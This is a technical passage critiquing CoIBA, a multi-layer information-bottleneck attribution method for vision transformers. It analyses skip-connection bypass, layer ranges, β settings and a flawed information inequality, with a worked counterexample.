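Attributions from two layers can also differ because their bottlenecks test different things. Noise added to a token after block 2 removes its information before the remaining ten blocks can use it. By the time noise is added at the same position after block 8, earlier blocks may already have copied that information to other tokens. A token can therefore be indispensable at the early layer but useless at the later one.

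This may be why Hong and colleagues' maps of a person holding a racket shift from the person to the racket with depth. Perhaps the network uses the person's arm to recognise the blurred shape beside it as a racket. By block 8, the racket's tokens would already contain that information, and the network could classify the image without the person's tokens. The early and late maps would then both be correct. A researcher could test this explanation by preventing the racket's tokens from attending to the person's in the early blocks and checking whether the predicted label changes.

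Measurements of attention make such a shift plausible. In CLIP-L/14, Izadi and colleagues found that patches of an object attended increasingly to other patches of the same object up to the middle layers. In later layers, attention within the object fell and attention to the background rose. They also varied how many layers their insertions covered, always starting from the first. Stopping early transferred mostly simple features with little evidence about the class, while continuing into the last layers made the maps less reliable. Stopping at an intermediate layer worked best, and they chose two thirds of the depth.

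Schaffer and colleagues saw a related change in ViT-B/16. Decoding didn't separate object tokens from background tokens in the early layers, but increasingly did with depth. The early tokens contain everything needed to compute the class evidence that a late bottleneck measures, but they don't yet contain that evidence in the same form.

Whether a layer misses evidence therefore depends on what the user wants to know. An early bottleneck is better for finding which parts of the photograph the network needs, because little information has moved between tokens yet. However, its scores may be more distorted by the overestimated penalty for keeping neighbouring patches that look alike. A late bottleneck is better for finding which processed tokens the final decision still depends on. Averaging the two sets of scores gives a single map that doesn't show either exactly.

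### Contributions by block and head

Because of the skip connections, the class token's final vector is a sum. Before the last normalisation,

c₁₂ = c₀ + Σₗ (aₗ + mₗ)

where c₀ is the starting vector, aₗ is what attention adds in block l, and mₗ is what the feed-forward step adds. For ViT-B/16 this makes 24 contributions. The attention part splits further, as *TraceCLIP* (2026) uses for CLIP:

aₗ = Σₕ Σᵢ A₀ᵢ Wₕ LN(xᵢ)

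Here h indexes the heads and i the tokens, and the class token is token 0. A denotes each head's attention weights, and W its matrix. Each term is the contribution of one token through one head. *TraceCLIP* sums each patch token's terms over the heads and compares the result with captions to find out what the token contributed.

This kind of sum shows where evidence entered the class token. A large term from block 3 is still in the class token after block 8 unless a later step cancelled it, so a complete cut there will include it. Large contributions from many blocks are therefore compatible with the complete-cut objection. The sum also counts only direct contributions. A head in block 2 may add nothing useful to the class token and still be essential, because it updates a patch token that a head in block 9 uses.

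Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured how much earlier layers explain about later ones in CLIP in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* They trained a model to reconstruct the output of each feed-forward step from small sets of features taken at that layer and all earlier layers, then scored each source layer by its share of the reconstruction. The layer itself contributed most of the reconstruction for patch tokens, but contributions for the class token were spread across many layers, and several early layers scored at least as high as the last layer.

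They then kept or removed source layers in the reconstruction of the last feed-forward step of ViT-B/32. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the full reconstruction gave an accuracy of 80.54%. Keeping only the four highest-scoring of the 12 source layers gave 80.56%, while removing only the highest-scoring one lowered accuracy to 74.94%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, keeping only the top four lowered accuracy from 61.31% to 59.96%, nearly as much as removing the highest-scoring layer, which lowered it to 59.68%.

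So the credit is widely spread, but a few layers account for most of the effect on accuracy. The experiment covers only one of the 24 contributions to the class token and does not decompose attention. An early layer may also get credit because its features are still present in the class token at the end, where the last layer could read them directly. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the class token's contents build up over many layers, but none that a bottleneck at one layer would miss them.

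Research on individual heads has so far addressed a narrower question. Maliha and Hougen, in *CIGMA*, looked for heads that make a model rely on the background. For each image they first fitted a mask that keeps the prediction with as few pixels as possible, and treated what it kept as the foreground. They then replaced the background with the image's average colour and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Call this change B. A head's score is the average of

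B − B₍₋ₕ₎

over many images, where B₍₋ₕ₎ is the same change after switching off head h. A high score means that the model depends less on the background without that head.

The models were InternVL2-26B and two versions of LLaVA, all of which combine a vision transformer with a language model. Of the 16 highest-scoring heads, 4 were in blocks 1 to 4, 8 in blocks 5 to 12 and 4 in later blocks. The early and middle groups both average one of these heads per block, although Maliha and Hougen conclude that the heads are concentrated in the middle. Switching off only the early, middle or late group lowered the background's share of the influence by 0.015, 0.035 or 0.018, which is about 0.004 per head in every group. The heads that carry background evidence seem to be spread over much of the network's depth, with no clear peak in the middle.

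The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret. *CIGMA* reports that removing the selected heads raised accuracy by 7.6 to 24.8 percentage points, yet removing any one of the three groups lowered it by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Either the groups interact strongly or the two comparisons use different baselines. The evidence for the heads' location is stronger, because rankings from different random samples of images correlated at 0.92 or more.

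Heads in early, middle and late blocks all take part in the decision, and the class token gathers its contents over many of those blocks. In this sense Hong and colleagues are right that the decision-making process extends across layers, and no single map can describe it. Their stronger claim, that one layer neglects evidence, holds when information can bypass the noise or when the fit discards a redundant copy of the evidence. Extra layers help with the first problem only if they block the bypass, and repeated fits at one layer might address the second just as well.

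## Sharing one mask across several layers

The simplest way to use several layers is to run IBA at each one separately and combine the finished maps. Hong and colleagues tried this first and called it IBA*. They compared it with ordinary IBA on ViT-B/16 and on DeiT-B, a vision transformer of the same size trained on a smaller dataset. They measured performance as the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

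Combining the maps from different layers helped on images that the model classified confidently, such as a hyena with a class probability of 86%, but gave no clear gain on hard images, such as a set of parallel bars with a probability of 20%. It also needs a separate fit for every layer.

A combined map also depends on how the user weights the layers. If the fit at layer 3 keeps four times as many bits as the fit at layer 9, a plain sum mostly reproduces the map from layer 3. Rescaling every map to the same total removes this imbalance, but then a layer where the fit kept almost no information counts as much as the others. Hong and colleagues describe their combination only as linear, without specifying the weights. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, 2024) deals with a similar problem for attribution methods in general. It leaves out the first few layers when it aggregates scores, because some layers are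 noisy.

Separate fits also can't test whether the network can do without a patch at several layers at once, because each fit adds noise at only one layer. Weighting can't fix this limitation, but CoIBA tests several layers together.

### How CoIBA works

CoIBA inserts a bottleneck at every layer in a chosen range and fits one damping mask for all of them. The mask has one value, λ, for each patch token. In ViT-B/16, that makes 196 values, each applied to all 768 numbers in its token, compared with 150,528 values when IBA masks the patch tokens feature by feature.

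Hong and colleagues chose one mask value per token, rather than one per channel, because the same channel represents different features at different layers. There is no reason to expect a value that suits channel 300 at layer 4 to suit it at layer 9. Position in the grid is the only thing that tokens at different layers clearly have in common, and a standard ViT keeps the same grid throughout.

The image first passes through the layers before the range without any noise. At each targeted layer l, the bottleneck then computes

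Zₗ = λR′ₗ + (1 − λ)εₗ

At the first targeted layer, R′₁ is the ordinary signal R₁. The network continues from the noisy version Z₁, so the signal that reaches the second bottleneck, R′₂, already reflects the noise added at the first. The process repeats at each remaining targeted layer, and the network then computes its class scores.

The noise εₗ is Gaussian, with the mean and variance of layer l's activations in the unmodified network. Each layer needs its own statistics because activations differ in scale between layers. Using the clean statistics keeps each bottleneck's output close to what the following steps normally receive, but R′ₗ may already have drifted from them.

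*From independent patches to coordinated attention* raises a general concern about bottleneck methods for trained networks, with CoIBA among its examples. These methods test a model under disturbances that were absent from its training, so the results may not reflect how it normally behaves. Adding noise at many layers probably makes this problem worse than adding it at one.

The fit is almost the same as in IBA, with the same starting value, optimiser and number of steps, and the loss again combines cross-entropy with an information penalty. CoIBA penalises only the information at the first bottleneck, rather than the sum over all of them, relying on a bound that is supposed to cover the rest. Each α receives gradients from all the targeted layers, so a patch's λ can stay high if the network relies on that patch at any one of them.

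To produce the map, CoIBA aggregates the information from each layer. Hong and colleagues give no formula for this step, but IBA's cost formula gives the score of one token at one layer. With the same λ for all 768 channels, it is

768 × {−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²m] − ½}

where m is the average of r² over the channels, and r is the standardised activation as before. At λ = 0.5, a token with typical activations (m = 1) scores 340 nats, and a token whose activations are twice as far from their means (m = 4) scores 628.

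Only m can vary between layers, because they all share the same λ. If one layer contributes more to a token's score than another, the token's activations are more unusual at that layer. This doesn't mean the network needs the token more there, so splitting the map by layer would not show where the network used the evidence.

### Settings and cost

The ranges of layers in CoIBA, 4 to 12 in base models and 8 to 24 in large ones, can be read in two ways. Hong and colleagues searched over starting layers from 0 to 23 and final layers from 1 to 24, which suggests that they count from zero and exclude the end point, as many programming languages do. "4 to 12" would then mean the last eight blocks of ViT-B/16, and "4 to 6" only two. If both numbers count from one and include the end point, these two ranges contain nine and three blocks.

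CoIBA takes 0.062 seconds per map on ViT-B/16 and 0.174 seconds on ViT-L/16, compared with 0.060 and 0.168 for IBA. The difference is small because each step of the fit still needs only one forward and one backward pass, and mixing in noise takes little time compared with attention. For the 6,000 images in Hong and colleagues' main tests, CoIBA would take about 6 minutes on ViT-B/16, while 12 separate IBA fits per image would take about 72 minutes. Either is fast enough for explaining a single decision.

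### Shared and separate masks

Hong and colleagues tested whether sharing the mask helps by comparing CoIBA with a version that fits a separate mask at each layer. They scored the maps with ROAD (remove and debias), a test that replaces between 20% and 80% of an image's pixels with filled-in values. One run removes the most relevant pixels first and another removes the least relevant first. A good map produces a large difference between the two runs. The shared mask did better on both a standard ViT-B/16 and one trained with CLIP.

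They explain this by compensation. A mask fitted at one early layer may compress too much and discard evidence, while a shared mask must also keep what the deeper layers need. To support this explanation, they extended the range step by step from layer 4 alone to layers 4 to 12. As the range grew, more information passed through the first bottleneck, and the noisy network classified more images correctly.

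The loss would produce much of this change even if the single-layer fit had missed no evidence. The penalty counts information only at the first bottleneck, so keeping a token open adds the same penalty however many layers share the mask. Closing the token does more damage when the range is long, because noise is then added to it at every targeted layer. The optimiser therefore keeps more signal. Lowering β in a single-layer fit would also raise both the information and the accuracy. A better test would adjust β until both methods let through the same number of bits, then compare their maps.

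The comparison with separate masks has a similar weakness. If only the first bottleneck carries a penalty, nothing pushes separate masks at later layers to close. They need a penalty at every layer, and Hong and colleagues argue that balancing these penalties takes an extensive search. They don't specify which penalty they used for the separate masks in this test. The shared mask may have done better because it is easier to tune, which is a practical advantage but weaker evidence for compensation.

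### Whole tokens or single channels

Unlike IBA, CoIBA uses several layers and masks whole tokens. Hong and colleagues separated the effects of these changes by running both methods with one mask value per token and with one per channel. Using one value per token improved CoIBA's ROAD scores at every level of confidence and improved IBA on images with low confidence.

Combining separate maps did not help on low-confidence images, but IBA, a single-layer method, improved on them just by masking whole tokens. Part of CoIBA's advantage over IBA on these images may therefore have little to do with the number of layers. The fairest single-layer baseline for CoIBA is IBA with a whole-token mask, but most comparisons use the original IBA.

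Whole-token masks may help because a per-channel mask can preserve the label while passing little information, by keeping a few informative channels at many positions and replacing the rest with noise. Keeping ten channels of a token at λ = 0.9 adds about 34 nats to the information penalty if each is two standard deviations above its mean. Keeping all 768 channels at the same λ adds about 1,700 nats if each is one standard deviation from its mean. A whole-token mask can select only positions, which are what the map is meant to rank.

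### Before attention, before the feed-forward step or between them

Hong and colleagues also tried three places for the bottleneck inside each block. Deletion comes first in each pair of scores below.

| Place of the bottleneck | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 trained with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | 12.81 / 62.47 | 11.59 / 53.86 | 15.90 / 64.87 |
| Before the feed-forward step | 15.71 / 57.56 | 13.41 / 51.12 | 17.74 / 62.07 |
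| Between the two | 17.53 / 56.31 | 13.53 / 52.39 | 19.52 / 61.97 |

*Deletion (lower is better) and insertion (higher is better) for CoIBA, from Hong and colleagues.*

Adding noise before attention gave the best scores on all three models. Hong and colleagues add it at the normalisation layer that precedes self-attention. In the ViT block of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the skip connection branches off before this layer. If the code follows the written description, the skip connection therefore carries a clean copy of every patch token past every bottleneck. The next bottleneck then receives a signal that depends on both this clean copy and the noisy output of the previous bottleneck.

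The two-block example with one patch shows what a shared mask does in this position. If only block 1 has a bottleneck, the class token ends as

(1 + λ)s + (1 − λ)ε

With bottlenecks in both blocks and the same λ, it ends as

2λs + (1 − λ)(ε₁ + ε₂)

When the mask closes completely, the class token in the first case is s + ε, and the classifier still returns "dog" 84% of the time, as before. In the second case only noise is left, and the classifier returns "dog" 24% of the time. Closing the mask carries little penalty when the range is too short, but a large one when the range covers both blocks, which favors keeping it open. Sharing the mask over a long range therefore matters when the noise is placed before attention.

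Noise added before the feed-forward step should block much less information, since attention can still read clean patch tokens. The resulting map's insertion score is still 41.9 points above its deletion score on ViT-B/16, about the same gap as single-layer IBA achieves on that model. So a map can do fairly well on these tests even when the noise leaves the path from the patches to the class token open. The tests measure how well a map ranks pixels, so they provide little evidence for a guarantee about regions that score zero.

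The bottleneck between the two steps did worst on ViT-B/16. If it covers the whole token, including the part from the skip connection, it should block more of the patch's information than the other two. The poor result may come from the shared mask rather than the position. When noise covers the whole token, the damping accumulates across layers. After nine bottlenecks, only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the original signal remains at λ = 0.9, and only 0.2% at λ = 0.5. Mask values in the middle of the scale then behave almost like zero. Settings that suit one position therefore won't give the best result at another that needs gentler damping.

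### Which layers to include

The range has a larger effect than the position. Hong and colleagues varied the first and last layers separately and grouped the images by the model's confidence in the target class.

| Layers | ViT-B, 80–100% | DeiT-B, 80–100% | CLIP ViT-B, 80–100% | ViT-B, 0–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–12 | 17.30 / 75.66 | 17.54 / 66.12 | 22.70 / 75.36 | 1.20 / 23.86 |
| 4–12 | 16.83 / 75.64 | 16.63 / 66.29 | 20.58 / 75.56 | 1.27 / 24.40 |
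| 6–12 | 18.58 / 75.24 | 15.62 / 66.02 | 21.37 / 74.93 | 1.11 / 21.45 |
| 8–12 | 22.37 / 72.65 | 17.42 / 64.38 | 23.49 / 73.12 | 1.53 / 15.44 |
| 4–10 | 16.86 / 75.66 | 19.40 / 64.56 | 22.19 / 75.31 | 2.81 / 17.34 |
| 4–8 | 19.18 / 74.24 | 25.10 / 50.75 | 25.95 / 73.52 | 2.85 / 11.94 |
| 4–6 | 27.88 / 62.34 | 36.85 / 50.18 | 40.42 / 63.98 | 4.17 / 13.04 |

*Deletion / insertion for CoIBA, by the model's confidence in the class. Selected from Hong and colleagues, who also give 16.32 for DeiT-B's deletion score at layers 4–12.*

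For confident ViT-B images, a range ending at layer 6 scores 27.88/62.34, and one ending at layer 12 scores 16.83/75.64. The starting layer matters much less. On confident images, moving it from 4 to 2 slightly worsens the scores of all three models, and DeiT-B does best when the range starts at layer 6. Hong and colleagues conclude that including more layers consistently improves the maps. Their figures support this fairly well for extending the range to later layers, but not for starting it earlier.

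The skip-connection bypass would produce this kind of asymmetry. After the last bottleneck, the class token can attend to patch tokens that still contain clean signal, so a range that ends early lets evidence through. A late start is less harmful if the class token takes in little information during the early blocks. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* gives some evidence for this in ViT-B/16. It compares the length of the vector on each skip connection with the length of what the attention or feed-forward step adds to it. The class token stays mostly unchanged in the first half of the network, and these steps change it much more in the second half. Patch tokens show the opposite pattern. A range that ends at layer 6 would then stop just before the class token takes in most of its information.

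Comparing ranges of equal length helps to separate the bypass explanation from a simpler one, that short ranges might do badly just because less noise enters the network, which leaves the penalty too strong. Layers 4–8 and 8–12 contain the same number of bottlenecks, but DeiT-B's gap between insertion and deletion is 25.7 points for the first range and 47.0 for the second. The location of the noise must therefore matter in DeiT-B, and the later range does better, as the bypass explanation predicts. With CLIP, the later range leads by only 2 points. In the standard ViT-B, the earlier range does better, by 55.1 to 50.3, although it leaves the last four attention steps free of noise.

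Perhaps ViT-B can't make much use of the clean copy. A patch token with λ near zero reaches the later blocks with its layer 4 contents, plus updates that attention computed from noise. Those blocks learned to process tokens that had been updated normally. The signal has bypassed the bottlenecks, but the network may no longer be able to extract the class from it. The bypass probably explains much of the pattern in DeiT-B and only part of it in the other two models.

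A comparison with single-layer IBA supports the same conclusion. For layers 4–6, CoIBA's gap on ViT-B is at most 34.8 points in the confidence groups that Hong and colleagues list, while IBA at layer 6 averages 41.8 over all images. Two or three bottlenecks therefore almost certainly did worse than one. If IBA's noise covered the whole token, the bypass would explain this, though the two methods also differed in β and in the shape of the mask. Repeating the test of ranges with noise on the whole token would settle the question, because if the bypass is the cause, including early layers should then reduce the gap much less.

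For ViT-B, stopping at layer 10 instead of 12 makes no difference on high-confidence images, but on low-confidence images it narrows the gap from 23.1 to 14.5 points. Late layers may matter more when the decision is close. On the low-confidence images, the insertion score of 24.40 for layers 4–12 also exceeds the class probability of every whole image, which is at most 20%. Parts of these images must therefore give the class a higher probability than the full image does. The mask may be leaving out evidence for other classes, so a high insertion score on a low-confidence image may come from improving the model's answer rather than explaining it.

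### Two values of β

Hong and colleagues give β = 1 for CoIBA in their main text, but the table of settings in their supplement lists 10. The supplement also reports how often the noisy network still gives the correct label at each value of β.

| β | ViT-B, originally right | ViT-B, originally wrong | DeiT-B, originally right | DeiT-B, originally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.0 | 86.6 | 100.0 | 90.1 |
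| 0.1 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 98.8 | 88.8 | 99.8 | 94.5 |
| 10 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 36.6 | 43.3 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

*Accuracy in percent with CoIBA's noise in place, split by whether the unmodified model classified the image correctly. From Hong and colleagues.*

At β = 10, ViT-B loses the correct label on about 85% of the images it originally classified correctly, so low scores in those maps prove nothing. When they discuss these results, Hong and colleagues say they chose β = 1, so the 10 in the settings table is probably an error, and 1 is the better value for reproducing CoIBA.

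A β of 10 worked for IBA on ResNet-50, where the fitted masks even raised accuracy. The β values of IBA and CoIBA aren't comparable, though, even if both methods average the penalty over features. IBA can preserve the prediction by keeping a few well-chosen channels, whereas CoIBA is penalized for all 768 channels of each token it keeps. The same β therefore compresses CoIBA's signal much more relative to what the prediction needs.

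Another problem is that the mask can evidently still steer the network to the label used in the fit, even though reducing it from 150,528 values to 196 limits how precisely it can act. The columns for originally wrong images show that at β = 1, the mask corrects 88.8% of ViT-B's errors, which raises the model's overall accuracy from 81.8% to about 97%.

### What one mask can't express

A patch can be necessary in early layers and useless in later ones, as the person's arm may be in the racket photograph. Separate masks could keep the arm's tokens at layers 4 to 6 and drop them afterwards. A shared mask has to keep λ high at every layer because the arm is necessary early on, so it marks the arm the same way as a patch that is necessary throughout.

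A high score therefore means at most that the network needs the patch at some layer in the range. Hong and colleagues write that CoIBA guarantees highlighted regions are "important in all targeted layers", but that doesn't follow from the fit, which never adds noise to a patch at one layer while leaving it clean at the others. The guarantee can apply only to low scores, where the prediction holds despite noise at all the targeted layers together, and even then a clean skip connection weakens it.

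Tokens that change their role cause a related difficulty. For example, a high-norm token in the sky may start to store information about the whole image only halfway through the network. If the prediction depends on that information, the shared mask has to keep the token in every layer, including those where it still describes only sky, and the user can't tell from the mask that the token became important late in the network.

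Conversely, a token may provide useful context in early layers, while its contents may support a competing class in later ones. Separate masks could keep the first signal and remove the second, but a shared mask has to keep both, remove both or take an intermediate value that may be wrong at every layer.

Fitting CoIBA to shorter ranges of layers may not reliably show when a patch matters. With noise before attention, a range that ends early lets evidence bypass the bottlenecks, so a patch could look unnecessary in that range only because later blocks use its clean copy.

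*From independent patches to coordinated attention* goes to the other extreme and gives each attention head at each layer its own bottleneck, which makes 36 in a small ViT with 12 blocks of three heads. These bottlenecks measure what each head writes into each patch token, so they can show which block and head moved the information. However, the network has to be trained with them in place. For an existing classifier, a compromise would be two mask values per token, one for the first half of the range and one for the second, with noise on the whole token and a penalty on both halves. In the racket photograph, this could show whether the arm stops mattering, but the penalties would again need balancing.

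## Replacing the sum over layers with one bound

CoIBA adds noise at every targeted layer but penalises information only at the first. Hong and colleagues justify the single penalty with an inequality, which they also use to support their claim that discarded signal is unnecessary in every targeted layer. The inequality often holds for the estimate of mutual information that CoIBA computes, but it can fail for the true value. A weaker form of the claim holds without the inequality.

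### One β for every layer

Number the targeted layers from 1 to n. R₁ is the clean signal at the first bottleneck, Zₗ is the noisy signal after bottleneck l, and Z₀ is another name for R₁. Hong and colleagues start from an objective with one penalty per layer:

max I(Zₙ;Y) − (1/n) Σₗ βₗ I(Zₗ₋₁;Zₗ)

The first part rewards information about the label Y that remains after the last bottleneck. Each term in the sum measures how much information a noisy signal shares with the one before it.

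The amount of information differs between layers, so each layer needs its own βₗ, which has to be tuned. Hong and colleagues searched over four values of β. Choosing among those four values at each of eight layers gives 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations.

Dai, Zhu and Wipf (2018) used almost the same sum in *Compressing Neural Networks using the Variational Information Bottleneck* to find neurons that a network can do without. They penalised the mutual information I(hᵢ;hᵢ₋₁) between each pair of neighbouring layers h, with a separate coefficient for each layer. They report that one coefficient for all layers is often enough, and that separate coefficients help when layers differ greatly in complexity. Their final loss leaves out a term that is hard to compute, so, as they acknowledge, it is no longer a strict upper bound. They defend it with separate arguments about which neurons it removes. *From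 independent patches to coordinated attention* also keeps the whole sum, with a single β for all 36 attention heads. Both methods train the network under the penalty, so its weights can adapt, whereas CoIBA has to work with weights that are already fixed.

### The two premises

Hong and colleagues avoid the search by keeping only the first term:

max I(Zₙ;Y) − β I(R₁;Z₁)

They justify the change with the inequality

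I(R₁;Z₁) ≥ (1/n) Σₗ I(Zₗ₋₁;Zₗ)

If the bound holds, lowering its left side also lowers an upper limit on the average over all layers. The first of the paper's two reasons for the bound is that the forward pass adds no information, so the mutual information of intermediate layers can't exceed the mutual information between the model's input and output. Taken literally, this reverses the data processing inequality. In a chain A → B → C → D, processing at either end can only lose information, so I(A;D) ≤ I(B;C).

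The other reason is that repeated noise makes each term smaller than the last:

I(Zₗ;Zₗ₊₁) ≤ I(Zₗ₋₁;Zₗ)

This would be enough by itself, because an average can't exceed its largest term. But the data processing inequality doesn't imply it. For a chain R₁ → Z₁ → … → Zₙ, that theorem gives

I(R₁;Zₗ) ≤ I(R₁;Z₁)

Here one end stays fixed at the clean signal, and information about it can only fall. In CoIBA's sum both ends move. Z₁ is a mixture of signal and noise, and Z₂ can carry information about either:

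I(Z₁;Z₂) = I(R₁;Z₂) + I(Z₁;Z₂|R₁)

The last term is the information Z₂ carries about the noise from the first bottleneck. This information has nothing to do with the image, but it counts towards the sum.

### A counterexample with one feature

A single feature is enough to break the second premise. The numbers here follow from the definitions and are not published findings. Let R₁ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let λ be 0.9, and let the noise have mean 0 and variance 1. The layers between the bottlenecks pass their input on unchanged. Then

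Z₁ = 0.9R₁ + 0.1ε₁

Z₂ = 0.9Z₁ + 0.1ε₂ = 0.81R₁ + 0.09ε₁ + 0.1ε₂

Z₁ is close to +0.9 or −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each, so it almost always determines the sign of R₁. That sign is 1 bit, all the information in R₁. The sign can be read from Z₂ too. Given the sign, Z₂ has variance 0.0081 + 0.01 = 0.0181. The 0.01 is new noise and the 0.0081 comes from ε₁, so Z₂ carries another ½ log₂(0.0181/0.01) = 0.43 bits about Z₁. The second term is therefore 1.43 bits.

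| Bottleneck | About the clean signal, I(R₁;Zₗ) | About the previous step, I(Zₗ₋₁;Zₗ) | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.19 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 3.00 |

*Bits for one feature that is +1 or −1, with λ = 0.9 at every bottleneck.*

The average of the three true terms is 1.36 bits, more than the first term, so the inequality fails.

The failure can be much larger in a layer of realistic size. If the images come from a set of 50,000, R₁ can carry at most log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, however many features it has, but noise has no such limit. With ViT-B/16's 150,528 patch features, the same λ and unchanged signals between bottlenecks, the second term would include about 64,000 bits about the first bottleneck's noise.

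The premise does hold for some signals. If R₁ were Gaussian with variance 1, the first two terms would be 3.18 and 3.04 bits, because a continuous signal starts with far more information to lose. So Hong and colleagues' inequality depends on an unstated assumption about the activations.

Replacing each I(Zₗ₋₁;Zₗ) in the sum with I(R₁;Zₗ) would easily fix this. The data processing inequality does order the new terms, as long as the chain is intact. They would also suit attribution better, because the original terms count noise from one layer that is retained in the next, which an attribution map shouldn't measure.

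### Why the computed estimate behaves better

Like IBA, CoIBA estimates mutual information using the average KL divergence from a Gaussian stand-in, rather than computing the true value. In the example, these estimates fall from layer to layer while the true terms rise.

Because all the bottlenecks share one mask, λ is the same at each, and only the mean squared standardised activation in the formula for the estimate can differ between layers. If mₗ is its value at the input to bottleneck l, the estimate there exceeds the estimate at the first bottleneck by ½λ²(mₗ − m₁) nats per feature. The first estimate is therefore at least as large as the average estimate whenever m₁ is at least as large as the average of all the mₗ.

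In the example, m₁ is 1 and m₂ is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. When layers leave the signal unchanged, the rule is

mₗ₊₁ = λ²mₗ + (1 − λ)²

This starts at 1 and falls towards (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), which is about 0.05 for λ = 0.9. Each bottleneck shrinks the signal, and a smaller signal has a smaller estimate.

The estimates also lie above the true values, as Schulz and colleagues showed for a single layer. So if the estimates are in the right order, the first estimate is above the average of the true terms. In the example, the first estimate is 3.19 bits and the average is 1.36 bits. The penalty in CoIBA's loss can therefore be a valid upper bound even where the inequality used to justify it is false.

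The order can still reverse because CoIBA fits its mask to one image, and m₁ need not be near 1 for a single image. For example, a feature exactly at its mean has m₁ = 0. At λ = 0.5, its estimate rises from 0.32 nats at the first bottleneck to 0.35 at the second, because the noise added at the first has moved it away from the mean.

Real layers also transform the signal they pass on. Hong and colleagues place the noise at the normalisation layer before attention. If the noise is added after the rescaling, every token reaches the bottleneck at a standard size, and the shrinking that helped in the example disappears. The score then depends on how unusual the token's pattern of values has become. Suppose the channels' usual means account for a fifth of a normalised token's mean square, and all channels vary equally. Leaving aside the learned scale and offset, a token unrelated to the usual pattern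 has m = 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. At λ = 0.5 it scores 388 nats, compared with 340 for a typical token. If earlier noise makes later tokens unusual in this way, the first estimate is too small to cover the average. Anyone running CoIBA could check this by recording mₗ at each bottleneck during the fit, which takes almost no extra time.

Even when the bound is valid, it may be loose, because CoIBA keeps the estimate from the earliest layer it targets, where the overestimate that Zhang and colleagues describe is largest. Hong and colleagues argue that compensation from later layers reduces this problem. That compensation may let more signal through, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Starting at layer 4 instead of the first block probably helps more.

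### What the clean skip path changes

All of this assumes that each noisy signal depends on the image only through the one before it. When noise is added before attention, the skip connection still carries a clean copy of the signal, which breaks this assumption. R₁ → Z₁ → Z₂ is then not a Markov chain, so even the proof that I(R₁;Z₂) ≤ I(R₁;Z₁) no longer holds.

In the two-block example with one patch, let s be Gaussian with variance 1, like the noise, and let λ be 0.5 in both blocks. The class token ends as s + ½(ε₁ + ε₂), which carries ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits about s. The first term, I(R₁;Z₁), is 0.50 bits and its Gaussian estimate is 0.64 bits, so neither is an upper bound on the information that reaches the classifier.

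This happens because attention receives the same clean signal twice, with new noise each time, and adding the two noisy copies averages out some of the noise. With eight such blocks, the class token would carry 1.58 bits, about three times the true first term.

The inequality holds here because Z₁ and Z₂ share only 0.21 bits, so the average of the two terms is 0.35, below 0.50. But it no longer limits what the classifier receives. The total information passing through the bottlenecks, Σₗ I(R′ₗ;Zₗ), without dividing by n, still does. In this case it is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1 bit, which is above the 0.79 bits the classifier receives.

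Dividing by n hardly matters for the fit, since changing β has the same effect, but it does matter when interpreting CoIBA's penalty in bits. With a clean skip path, the first term measures the information in one reading of the patch, while the classifier may benefit from eight or nine readings.

### What remains of the every-layer guarantee

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that CoIBA guarantees "the discarded activation is unnecessary in every targeted layer to make a decision". This follows from sharing the mask across layers, though they credit the upper bound. When λ is 0 for a patch, every targeted layer receives noise in that patch's place, whether or not one layer's information exceeds another's. With separate masks, λ could be 0 for a patch at the first layer and nonzero at the others.

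The same reasoning holds approximately for small λ. A patch with a tiny score at the first bottleneck also has a tiny score at every later one, unless its activations become extreme later.

The phrase "in every targeted layer" is still too strong, because CoIBA tests all the layers together rather than one at a time. Suppose a classifier returns "dog" when its score is above 0. The rest of the image contributes 1, and one patch adds 2 in an early block and subtracts 2 in a later one, so the score is 1. If noise with mean 0 and a small spread replaces the patch in both blocks, the score stays near 1 and the label stays the same. If noise replaces it only in the early block, the score falls to about −1 and the label changes. A joint test would therefore find the patch unnecessary, even though it is necessary in the early block when the later block still has it.

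The clean skip path and the blocks before the range narrow the claim further. If the label survives in the noisy network, a score of zero supports the claim that the network can still reach the label when attention reads only noise from that patch token in all the targeted blocks, given what earlier blocks had already copied elsewhere. This result is useful, especially if the range runs to the last block, because no later attention step can then read a clean copy. It also covers more paths than a single bottleneck in the same position. A single bottleneck on all the tokens, skip path included, would give a simpler guarantee.

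### The bound against the sum

Hong and colleagues also compared the two objectives using ROAD, the test that removes pixels and fills in the gaps. Maps fitted with the single term scored better than maps fitted with the sum over layers, at every level of model confidence.

They report this comparison for Swin-B, which is less helpful than ViT-B/16 for judging the derivation. Swin transformers merge neighbouring patches as depth increases, so in Swin-B the grid shrinks from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7. The token vectors grow longer, but the number of features per layer still falls by a factor of eight. Layers can therefore differ in total information simply because they differ in size, and one mask has to fit four grid sizes.

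In a standard ViT, every layer has the same number of features, so with a shared mask the sum and the single term differ only through mₗ. If mₗ is the same at every layer, they are identical. Using a separate βₗ for each layer would hardly matter either, because apart from mₗ, changing one βₗ has the same effect as changing the average. The unequal amounts of information that motivated the search arise mainly when each layer has its own mask. A large gap between the two objectives on ViT-B/16 would mean that mₗ varies a lot between layers, which would also cast doubt on the bound.

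The single term may have performed better only because it is easier to tune, a caveat that also applies to the comparison of shared and separate masks. Comparing the two objectives at settings where they let through the same number of bits would test this.

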